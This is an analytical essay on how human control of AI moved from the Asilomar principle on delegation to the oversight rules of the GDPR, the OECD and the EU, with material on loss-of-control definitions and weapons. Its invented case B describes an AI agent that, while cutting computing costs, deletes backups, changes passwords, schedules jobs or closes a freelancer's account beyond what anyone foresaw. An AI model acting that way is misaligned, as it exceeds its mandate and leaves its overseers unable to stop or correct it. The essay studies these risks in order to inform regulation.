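# From Asilomar's Human Control Principle to Human Oversight in OECD and EU Texts on AI

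## Delegating decisions, overseeing them and losing control

Human control is a recurring aim in the codes and laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers, international organisations and governments have written since 2017. An early statement of it appears in the 23 principles that came out of a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. Under principle 16, humans should "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Delegating here means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person would otherwise make or take.

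Later texts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union (EU) instead use the terms human determination, human agency and, above all, human oversight. Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system in use and override or stop it. These texts typically deal with a person affected by one decision, such as a claimant or a patient.

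Asilomar's principle concerns whether to hand decisions to machines, and the later rule about checking single decisions may not derive from it. Europe already had rules on automated decisions about individuals, so an official who wanted a human to review a computer's output did not need Asilomar. If the language of oversight in the OECD and EU texts came from those European rules, the concern about delegation was not lost along the way, because it was never in these texts. It would then remain to explain why nobody added it.

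### Three things that "human control" can mean

Koulu (2020) observed in *Human Control over Automation* that people in the debate around EU policy often take ethical AI to require human control over automation. "Human control" covers at least three different powers, and a person may well have one without the others.

One form of control is the power to choose whether to delegate at all. People exercise it before the system produces any output, and they must be able to refuse. They also choose how much to delegate. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, distinguished letting Google Maps pick the route, which most people do, from letting the car pick the destination because it has worked out that the passenger wants to eat or shop. Letting the car pick the destination gives it part of the objective as well as the driving, whereas a passenger who delegates only the route still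 sets the objective. People must also be able to take the delegation back, or they can make the choice only once.

Checking or reversing a particular output is a different power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. According to the paper, an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise when something is wrong and the causal influence to change it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways people take part in running AI systems, counts a person as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. By that definition, someone who merely rubber-stamps every output is not overseeing the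 system, and an overseer does not have to be involved in every decision.

The remaining power is to direct, correct and shut down the system as a whole. "Loss of control" has become the usual name for a situation in which people can no longer reliably do these things. Writers disagree about how bad and how lasting it has to be. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in circulation and found no consensus. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, keeps the term for advanced systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the same year covers far more, including a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The bill's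 wording would arguably cover a program that briefly accessed the wrong folder, which the Singapore definition would clearly exclude.

Stix and colleagues respond by grading events on how severe they are and how hard they are to halt. A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The broad sense of the term (no reliable way to direct, correct or shut down a system) is more useful for interpreting rules than the strict one, because a rule can have an effect only while someone can still act on it.

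The term "human oversight" covers two of these powers: overriding a single output and stopping the whole system. Gaube and colleagues also describe "systemic" oversight, in which developers watch a system's behaviour over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. The word "oversight" in a legal text therefore does not settle which power the text grants. That depends on what the named person can actually do, and when.

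### An example from Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced a system that scored unemployed people. Jędrzej Niklas describes it in *Poland*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. The system used 24 data points about each person, some from registration and some from an interview at a computer, to sort people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third profile, which in practice brought very little help.

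Job centre clerks could accept or refuse each profile the system calculated. According to early statistics, they refused just under 1 in 100. This does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, since the clerks might have agreed with the rest. But Niklas reports that they rarely refused because they mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, which suggests rubber-stamping.

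The government made the decision to delegate for job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The clerks had no say in it and could not stop or change the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change, but it kept running. It took campaigners, a critical audit, a referral by the Human Rights Commissioner and a ruling of the Constitutional Court in 2018 to end the system. The government then moved to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

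This was a simple scoring formula, and nobody lost control of it in the sense that worries AI researchers. The government could scrap it and eventually did. Others had the powers the clerks lacked, and this is ordinary for people who work with automated systems, where different offices hold different powers. Loss of control is much rarer. It happens when nobody has power over the whole system, or when those who have it on paper find that it does not work.

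### Who issues the texts, and what force they have

The OECD is a forum in which 38 member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, compare and coordinate their policies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then adopt. The Commission can also ask outside experts for advice, and in 2018 it appointed 52 of them to its High-Level Expert Group on AI.

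| Kind of text | Example | Who stands behind it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private declaration | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | The people who choose to sign | None in law |
| Expert guidelines | Ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group, 2019 | Experts whom the Commission appointed | None in law, though the Commission can draw on them when it drafts a law |
| OECD Recommendation | Recommendation on AI, 2019, with revisions in 2023 and 2024 | Governments that adhere to it | Not legally binding, but a political commitment |
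| EU regulation | AI Act, 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council | Binding throughout the EU |

The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, but on AI it adopted the non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD says governments that adhere to a Recommendation are expected to do their best to implement it. A government that falls short faces some embarrassment in committee but no court proceedings.

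Expert guidelines have even less standing. The European Union's *Types of legislation*, an official guide, lists five kinds of legal act: regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions. The last two impose no obligations, and guidelines from an appointed group are not on the list. Regulations have the most force. They apply in their entirety across the EU, whereas a directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it.

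The differences in legal force affect the wording as well as enforcement. A declaration can refer to what "humans" should choose because nobody will ever have to decide which humans, or what happens if they choose badly. A regulation needs a duty that falls on an identifiable party and that an authority can inspect. An inspector can quickly check whether a particular employee can override a particular output, but not whether humanity chose to delegate the decision. An idea is therefore likely to narrow as it moves from a declaration towards a law, even if nobody involved means to abandon the broader version. A change of wording between Asilomar and Brussels is, taken alone, weak evidence of a change of mind.

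### Case A and case B

Two invented cases give each text something definite to apply to.

In case A, a public benefits office uses a system that scores claims. An official opens the claimant's file, sees the score, decides and signs. Someone more senior chose to bring the system in, perhaps years earlier. The official can depart from the score. If the scoring turns out to be bad, the office can switch the software off and go back to reading files by hand, which is slower, and nobody expects the change to be difficult. The doubt in case A is whether the official who signed made a decision or just passed on a number. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving each decision is the strongest but slowest form of human control, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of cases rises.

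Even a conscientious official in case A will miss some things. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the job-centre rules scored women differently from men, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. A clerk handling one file cannot see these differences, which appear only when someone compares many files. Gaube and colleagues assign that work to their systemic layer.

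In case B, a company gives a capable AI agent access to its computers and an open-ended task, such as cutting what the company spends on computing. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with each step depending on the results of the last.) The agent can read files, run programs, change settings and send messages. It works out for itself what needs deciding, so it is much closer to Conn's car that picks the restaurant than to the one that picks the route.

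Here the company delegates decisions mostly by setting what the agent can access. Stix and colleagues distinguish an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities its environment offers for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations it has to use them. They recommend keeping permissions to the minimum the task requires. With an open-ended task, though, the company does not know that minimum beforehand, and a tight limit makes the agent keep stopping for approval, which the company hoped to avoid by using an agent.

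Checking outputs is also harder in case B than in case A. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the roles a person might have: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, intervening during the work, inspecting the result, and investigating after an incident. Each role gives the person different information. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one low-level command. If the agent does something irreversible before it requests approval, the request only notifies the person and gives them no control.

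The distinction between checking outputs and controlling the whole system matters much more in case B than in case A. In case A, being able to reverse every output is nearly the same as controlling the system, because the outputs are scores, each one reaches a person before it has any effect, and a score that the official ignores does nothing. None of these conditions holds in case B, where actions take effect at once, there are too many to review, and some cannot be reversed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a related point about the standard models of oversight, in which a person approves each decision, monitors for exceptions, or sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It argues that all of them assume a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) whose output a human receives.

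Power over the whole system is also less certain in case B. The company can presumably end the agent's session, but the effects may continue if the agent has already scheduled jobs, changed passwords, sent messages to suppliers or started programs on other machines. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts, judged that AI systems were not yet capable of creating loss-of-control scenarios and that the evidence was too thin to say when they might be. It also warned, according to Computer Weekly, that agents acting autonomously make it harder for people to intervene before a failure occurs. Case B can go wrong in this more limited way without coming close to a loss of control in the strict sense.

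The two cases also differ in who could be harmed. Case A always involves a named claimant who can appeal against a letter, so a rule that protects people from bad decisions about them clearly applies. In case B, the agent may delete a backup, open a network connection or rewrite a program without making a decision about anyone, so such a rule does not apply to these actions.

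## Older rules on automated decisions and on weapons

French law restricted automated decisions about individuals 39 years before the Asilomar conference. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traced the EU's rules back to sections 2 and 3 of the French data protection act of January 1978. Under section 2, courts could not base a decision that involved judging a person's conduct on any automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private organisations could use such processing for these decisions but could not rely on it alone. Section 3 entitled everyone to know and dispute the data and logic behind automatic results used against them.

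The rule for courts was stricter, since a judge could not use a computer-generated profile even as one factor among several. The French parliament thus decided in advance that courts would not delegate any part of this judgement to a computer. The rule for everyone else only required a person to contribute something to each decision, and this weaker rule is the one that spread.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

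Portugal and Spain adopted similar rules in the early 1990s. In 1995 Directive 95/46/EC, the EU's first general law on data protection, extended the idea to every member state. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal effects on them or significantly affected them. The right applied only when the processing evaluated "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. On Bygrave's reading, the article therefore did not cover a bank's computer refusing cash to someone whose account was empty, but it would cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of the person's payment history.

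The European Commission gave two reasons for the rule while drafting the directive. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence when institutions decide from a "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it and abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

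The 1992 worry was about officials who are present but defer to the machine. A rule against solely automated decisions does not address this if any signature counts as human involvement. Bygrave argued that reading "solely" literally would make the article useless, because people write every program and so no decision is wholly automated. He proposed that a decision is solely automated when nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if the decision formally belongs to a person. The Commission had earlier given the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant purely because of the results of a computerised psychological test.

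There were two main exceptions. An organisation could automate a decision about a contract if the person got the contract they had asked for, or if the organisation protected their interests in another way, such as by letting them give their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it contained safeguards. Bygrave thought the contract exception was too generous. In his example, an automated service offers a bank customer a loan. The customer is pleased, but the program has ignored details that would have qualified them for a larger loan on better terms. Because the bank met the request, the customer has no protection.

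The remedy was also weak. A person who objected successfully could make the organisation review the criteria behind the decision, but could not make it change them. It was also unclear whether the right applied only if people objected. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Norway allowed them unless somebody objected. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it did not apply if any one of its conditions was missing.

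### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016, nine months before Asilomar, replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, keeps the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It no longer requires the processing to evaluate personal aspects, so its wording covers more kinds of decision than the directive's Article 15 did.

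An organisation may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The consent exception was new. In contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter comparing the two articles, concludes that Article 22 gives stronger protection on its face, but then raises doubts.

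A companion directive of 2016 on policing and criminal justice requires member states to ban solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless legislation authorises them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention. So when the EU's expert group cited Article 22 in its 2019 ethics guidelines, it was drawing on rules that legislators had adopted before the Asilomar principles were drafted.

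### When human involvement is a token gesture

The GDPR does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, in which Europe's data protection authorities then coordinated their work, addressed this in guidelines that it revised in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

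Human involvement is meaningful, rather than a token gesture, only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people take part and at what stage. This is close to Bygrave's 2000 reading, except that regulators could now ask an organisation for evidence.

The test is demanding and hard to apply from outside, because a job description can show whether someone has authority but not whether they considered all the data. The Polish job centre clerks had the authority to refuse a profile, but they would probably fail the test because they mostly lacked the time to do so. An organisation can fix such problems by giving staff fewer files or not punishing them for disagreeing.

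### When a score is itself a decision

The guidelines deal with an employee who passes on a machine's output, but in many industries one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the estimates to lenders. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

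Hesse's data protection authority rejected the applicant's complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In December 2023 the Court held (case C-634/21) that calculating the score is a solely automated decision by the agency if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

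The Court considered each condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was plainly automated profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain automated decision-making. The lender would have that duty but could not meet it, since it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score. An organisation could then avoid the rules by splitting the work between two companies.

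This shifts the focus from who signs the decision to how much the outcome depends on the machine. The agency's score can be the decision even if a loan officer signs every refusal. However, the ruling does not define "strongly", and the Wiesbaden case was easy because refusals were nearly automatic. A case in which the lender gave the score half the weight would be much harder to decide.

The Court also settled the disagreement between Belgium and Norway by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a person does not have to invoke. SCHUFA could still lawfully score people if an exception applied, so the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law authorised the practice. It expressed serious doubts, however, that the German provision was compatible with the GDPR.

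A right to contest a score is of little use to someone who does not know what produced it. When the EU adopted the GDPR, many commentators claimed it created a right to an explanation of every algorithmic decision, and other lawyers replied that it required only limited information about the logic involved. The Court addressed the question in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

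According to the Court, the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The agency could, for example, tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

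### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The present text starts from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, while the amended article would list the conditions under which they are allowed. The bigger practical change concerned contracts. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. The recital explaining the change, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would remove much of that obstacle by letting an organisation automate a decision that a human could also take. A bank could therefore automate its loan decisions even if it had enough staff to read the applications.

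EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). Member states in the Council then resisted the proposal. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

That draft may not match the Council's final position, because later texts reversed some earlier choices. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* describes one such reversal, which affected a different clause in the package, on using personal data to develop AI. The Council presidency moved that clause to a recital in May, and the next presidency returned it to the binding provisions in September.

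Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported for the German news site netzpolitik.org that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Summaries by the Society for Computers & Law and by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), in *Digital Rulebook*, list changes on pseudonymised data, research, breach notices and cookies, but neither mentions Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having dropped the amendment, though summaries can omit things.

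The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its members proposed 1,840 amendments, according to *Kraj cookie bannera*, an article in the Croatian business magazine Lider, and the lead negotiators want the committees to vote before February 2027. Negotiations between the two institutions can start only after that. Until they finish, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

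### Article 22 in the benefits office and in the company

In case A, where an official in a benefits office signs decisions after seeing a computer's score, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the official does. If the official reads the file and can depart from the score, the decision is not solely automated, so the claimant has no right to human intervention under Article 22 and must use the ordinary appeal. If the official always follows the score, the decision is solely automated and the office needs an exception. The claim does not rest on a contract, and someone who needs the money can hardly give free consent, so the office would need a law that authorises the practice. The claimant's safeguards would then depend on that law.

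If an outside company calculates the scores and officials reject nearly every claim with a bad score, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the company is making solely automated decisions. The ruling concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to benefits, but claimants would otherwise face the same gap in protection that the ruling addressed.

Even so, Article 22 protects one claimant at a time. With the kind of explanation required in the Dun & Bradstreet case, a single mother could learn how her score would change if her income were higher, but not whether the system ranks single mothers low in general, as the Polish one tended to. The article also gives claimants no say in whether the office should score people at all. The legislature can decide that when it considers whether to authorise full automation, but an office that keeps its officials meaningfully involved can introduce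 scoring without that authorisation.

In case B, where a company lets an AI agent cut its computing costs, most of what the agent does falls outside Article 22 because it is not a decision about a person. If the agent saved money by closing the account of a freelancer who depended on it, the article could apply, since the closure would significantly affect someone and nobody at the company would have considered it. The freelancer could contest the closure afterwards, but Article 22 would not have required the company to be able to stop the agent or to know what it was doing.

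Bygrave saw part of this problem in 2000. He asked whether software makes a "decision" when it adjusts an advertisement to a visitor's browsing history, and thought it probably does, partly because one can treat the programmer as the decision-maker. In a footnote he considered software agents so autonomous that their behaviour would be hard to connect with any particular human. He expected that the law could probably still attribute their decisions to people. He may well be right about legal responsibility, but a company can be fully liable for an agent it cannot stop.

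### Meaningful human control of weapons

A separate debate about weapons dealt with control over machines that act, as the agent in case B does. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the diplomatic discussion in 2013. (Its name refers to a provision on new weapons in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, not to data protection law.) *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) traces the phrase to a 2001 article on future warfare, whose author expected autonomous weapons to challenge such control.

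There is no agreed definition. McCoy and colleagues say people must be more than superficially involved if they are to control an automated system's effects and answer for them. Putting a human somewhere "in the loop" is not enough, nor is having someone set the parameters at the start and exercise no control afterwards. The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 also rule out token involvement, but they concern decisions about individual people. With a weapon, the question also covers how it behaves between launch and impact.

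Supporters usually justify the requirement on moral grounds, arguing that a decision to kill calls for judgement and empathy, which people have and machines arguably lack. They also argue that someone must answer for the harm. McCoy and colleagues note that under American law it may be unclear who, if anyone, is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

The remaining justification is safety. People can notice errors that a machine misses, especially in situations its designers did not anticipate. Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, for example, frequently overestimated the debts of people with highly variable incomes, whom its designers had not considered. Unlike the moral justification, this one depends on the facts. Airlines keep pilots in the cockpit to supervise the autopilot, but pilots are a frequent cause of accidents and can lose skills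 they seldom use. Where machines make fewer and milder mistakes than people, safety could be a reason against human control.

Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by the start of 2026. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference that year.

By then the phrase had spread beyond weapons. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark used it in a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI, asking how people could keep meaningful human control over an AI system after it begins to operate. That question is about the whole system and would cover the agent in case B. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held the Asilomar conference in 2017.

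## 2017: the Asilomar principle on choosing how and whether to delegate

The Asilomar conference was the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. It ran from 3 to 8 January 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute, then two and a half days of discussion among people from AI, economics, law and philosophy. Nick Bostrom of the Oxford centre spoke about how the problem of controlling AI interacts with strategies for governing it, but the programme covered much more than loss of control. A participant recalled in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the organisers wanted to discuss everything from technological unemployment and drones to superintelligence, meaning AI far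 more capable than people.

### How the organisers arrived at 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the principles. They compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI, starting from existing reports on its opportunities and threats, and reduced it to a set of principles by looking for overlap. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them backed.

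Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed the principles, compared them to a meta-analysis of earlier lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE (Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview*, 2017). If the organisers distilled ideas that were already in circulation, a European drafter could have found them in those earlier lists, which makes it harder to trace a later text back to Asilomar.

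The 90% is a share of the people the institute invited, and it measures agreement on wording more than on meaning. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed although he thought concern about superhuman AI distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also signed, but he thought people should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. A sentence both men could support had to leave that disagreement open. The psychologist Joshua Greene said the challenge was to make the principles general enough for agreement but not empty (Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview*, 2017).

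It is difficult to say how hard people fought over any one principle. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, remembered that in lunchtime discussions most of the principles sounded fine and a few needed changes (Conn's *Bart Selman Interview*, 2017), but Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not who said it. The institute's account does not identify which principles had competing versions, so principle 16 may have passed at once or after a long argument.

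### What the wording of principle 16 covers

Under principle 16, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The sentence ends with the phrase "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

"Whether" means that people can refuse to delegate a decision. "How" covers the terms of delegation, such as which part of the task to hand over, within what limits and with what checks. Neither word implies a preference for keeping a person involved. A government that deliberately let software decide every benefits claim, without any official reviewing them, would comply with principle 16. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same government would need a law with safeguards, so the older European rule is stricter on this point.

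Under the phrase about objectives, people choose the goal and the system finds a way to reach it. The phrase could mean that people may delegate only to pursue goals they have chosen, or it could just describe why people delegate. The principle doesn't specify whose goals count or what happens when groups want different things, so a company's wish to cut costs seems to qualify as easily as a parliament's wish to pay benefits to the right people.

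The principle does not mention monitoring a system, correcting it or switching it off. A generous reader can include all three under "how", but they are the core of what later texts call human oversight. People elsewhere were already discussing them. *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (Garbowski, 2017) mentions a proposal before the European Parliament at the start of 2017 that called for a kill switch on robots.

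It is also unclear who has to act. Principle 5 concerns "teams developing AI systems" and principle 9 "designers and builders", but principle 16 refers only to "humans". Conn asked Greene whether each person has to make the choice, or whether a company can make it while designing a product and the buyer implicitly accepts it. Greene replied that the principle applies to the choices of both consumers and producers. That is reasonable for a general principle, but it lets consumers and producers each assume that the other has chosen.

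The drafters also used a weak verb, writing that humans "should" choose, whereas catastrophic risks (principle 21) and self-improving systems (principle 22) "must" be subject to precautions. Neither verb is backed by a sanction. Greene noted that the principles are not legally binding, and Gizmodo found no provision for enforcing or updating them and no call for government oversight. Lin thought that norms could still change behaviour, noting that the United States had kept to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines without ever joining it. He also expected difficulties if norms were the main defence.

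### Was principle 16 the main statement on loss of control?

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are grouped under three headings: "Research Issues" (principles 1 to 5), "Ethics and Values" (6 to 18), and "Longer-term Issues" (19 to 23). The principles that bear on control appear under both of the last two headings.

| Principle | Heading | Systems it covers | What it asks for |
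| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, Value Alignment | Ethics and Values | Highly autonomous ones | A design that assures that goals and behaviour match human values |
| 16, Human Control | Ethics and Values | All | Humans choose how and whether to delegate |
| 17, Non-subversion | Ethics and Values | Highly advanced ones | Those who control the systems respect and improve social and civic processes |
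| 19, Capability Caution | Longer-term Issues | Future ones | No strong assumptions about upper limits on capability |
| 21, Risks | Longer-term Issues | All | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Longer-term Issues | Those that improve or copy themselves | Strict safety and control measures |

A reader in 2017 looking for the list's proposals on AI escaping human control would probably have turned to the last section, where principle 21 covers catastrophic and existential risks and principle 22 requires "control measures". Principle 16 appears alongside privacy and shared prosperity, which suggests that its drafters thought of it as an ethical rule about using AI.

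The headings are a crude guide, however. "Ethics and Values" also includes the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and the principle on value alignment, which many researchers regard as central to the safety of very capable systems. The wording is better evidence. Principles 10 and 17 apply only to "highly autonomous" or "highly advanced" systems, while principle 16 has no such qualifier and applies to a simple scoring formula as much as to a superintelligence. If the drafters had meant principle 16 mainly as a safeguard against powerful systems, they would probably have used a qualifier there too.

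Principle 10, on value alignment, is arguably the main statement instead. Yampolskiy called value alignment "just a fancy way of saying" that people should retain control of their machines (Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, 2017). Principle 10 also applies throughout a system's operation, whereas principle 16 concerns a choice that people may make once, before the system starts.

But alignment and control are different, because people can lose the ability to stop a system that shares their values and can keep control of one with terrible goals. Lin made a version of the second point when he told Gizmodo that an AI perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon. Principle 10 addresses one cause of loss of control, a system pursuing something its makers did not want, but it offers no fallback if alignment fails.

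In Principle 17, "control" means the control that some people have over AI. The principle addresses the danger that a government or company uses advanced systems to undermine elections or courts. It does not cover loss of control, because it applies only where somebody is in charge.

However, the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists follow-up articles on human control and value alignment, among others, and none with a title about non-subversion or recursive self-improvement. In the article on human control, Conn asked how people should handle control once AI becomes much smarter than they are. So at least one person at the institute thought that principle 16 covered this question.

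The Federation of German Scientists apparently did not use principle 16 to address the loss of control over AI. In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the federation, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) feared that a self-improving AI would make control and correction impossible. Yet their chapter on "Ethics and Values" skips principles 10, 16 and 17, and they discuss existential danger under the longer-term principles. They may have had no objection to principle 16, so the omission is only weak evidence.

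The Asilomar principles address loss of control in several places, with the most direct demands in principles 21 and 22. A European drafter could therefore have copied principle 16 word for word and still omitted most of the material on loss of control.

### Greene's doubt that anyone could violate the principle

The institute interviewed several participants about principle 16 during 2017, and Conn combined their answers in an article that November. Greene, the most sceptical, said it was unclear what violating the principle would mean, because people build AI systems and have therefore, in some sense, delegated every decision they make.

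He then offered a stricter reading, in which people must have consciously decided which decisions the machine makes. The operator of a walking robot, for example, does not choose where each foot lands but has accepted that the robot will choose, as long as its choice does not conflict with a higher-level command. Under this reading, a person either makes each decision or specifically delegates it.

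On this stricter reading, an office could violate principle 16 without noticing. In case A, the office delegated the calculation of a score but not the decision on each claim. If the officials gradually start to sign whatever the score suggests, the software in effect decides the claims, although nobody chose that. This is close to what happened with the job-centre clerks in Poland.

Greene worried mainly about systems that behave in flexible, open-ended ways. "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" he asked. An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it. The employer relies on shared assumptions, which are loose but very important.

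Case B has this problem. The company asked its agent to cut spending on computing, and the agent may do so by deleting backups that nobody has opened for a year. The company delegated the task but never the specific decision to destroy backups. It could have barred the agent from deleting anything, so delegating something does not strictly mean delegating everything. But such limits cover only what somebody thought of in advance, and an agent can combine permitted steps into a result that nobody considered. Greene hoped that there would be no "unknown unknowns" about which decisions a machine makes. The company cannot be sure of that with an open-ended task, and Greene expected the principle to be especially hard to implement for systems given such tasks.

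Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who took part in the conference, gave Gizmodo a more ordinary example of the principle. Google Maps kept showing a trip time of 48 minutes while he sat for an hour in a traffic jam caused by a mudslide. He eventually ignored it and took a roundabout way home that saved him hours. He thought people should pay attention to which decisions they are delegating and which they want to keep. Aguirre could take his decision back because he could see the stationary traffic, but an official in case A who has only the score and a thin file has no similar way to see that the score is wrong.

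### Whether control survives after people delegate

John Havens ran an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. In *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), Conn asked him whether, if automation flies better than some pilots, the pilot should be free to make a bad decision or the plane should take over. Havens replied that humans need to be in the loop until systems can show that removing humans is usually beneficial. But he also thought the most dangerous arrangement is to tell people to sit there because the system works 99% of the time, since even well-trained people may wait six hours or six weeks before anything goes wrong.

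The two halves of this answer are in tension, because a person who stays in the loop with a very reliable system is in the position that Havens called most dangerous. He recommended continued training, which may help but does not give the person more to do during those six weeks.

In case A, suppose the score is right for 99 files out of 100. An official who checks every file carefully will mostly confirm the score, and after a few months may well stop checking. A less accurate system would keep the official more alert. In case B, a person watching a long list of the agent's routine actions has the same difficulty and less time to react. Neither arrangement obviously violates principle 16, because a human chose it. Havens's warning is about choosing badly how to delegate, and the principle contains no standard for that choice.

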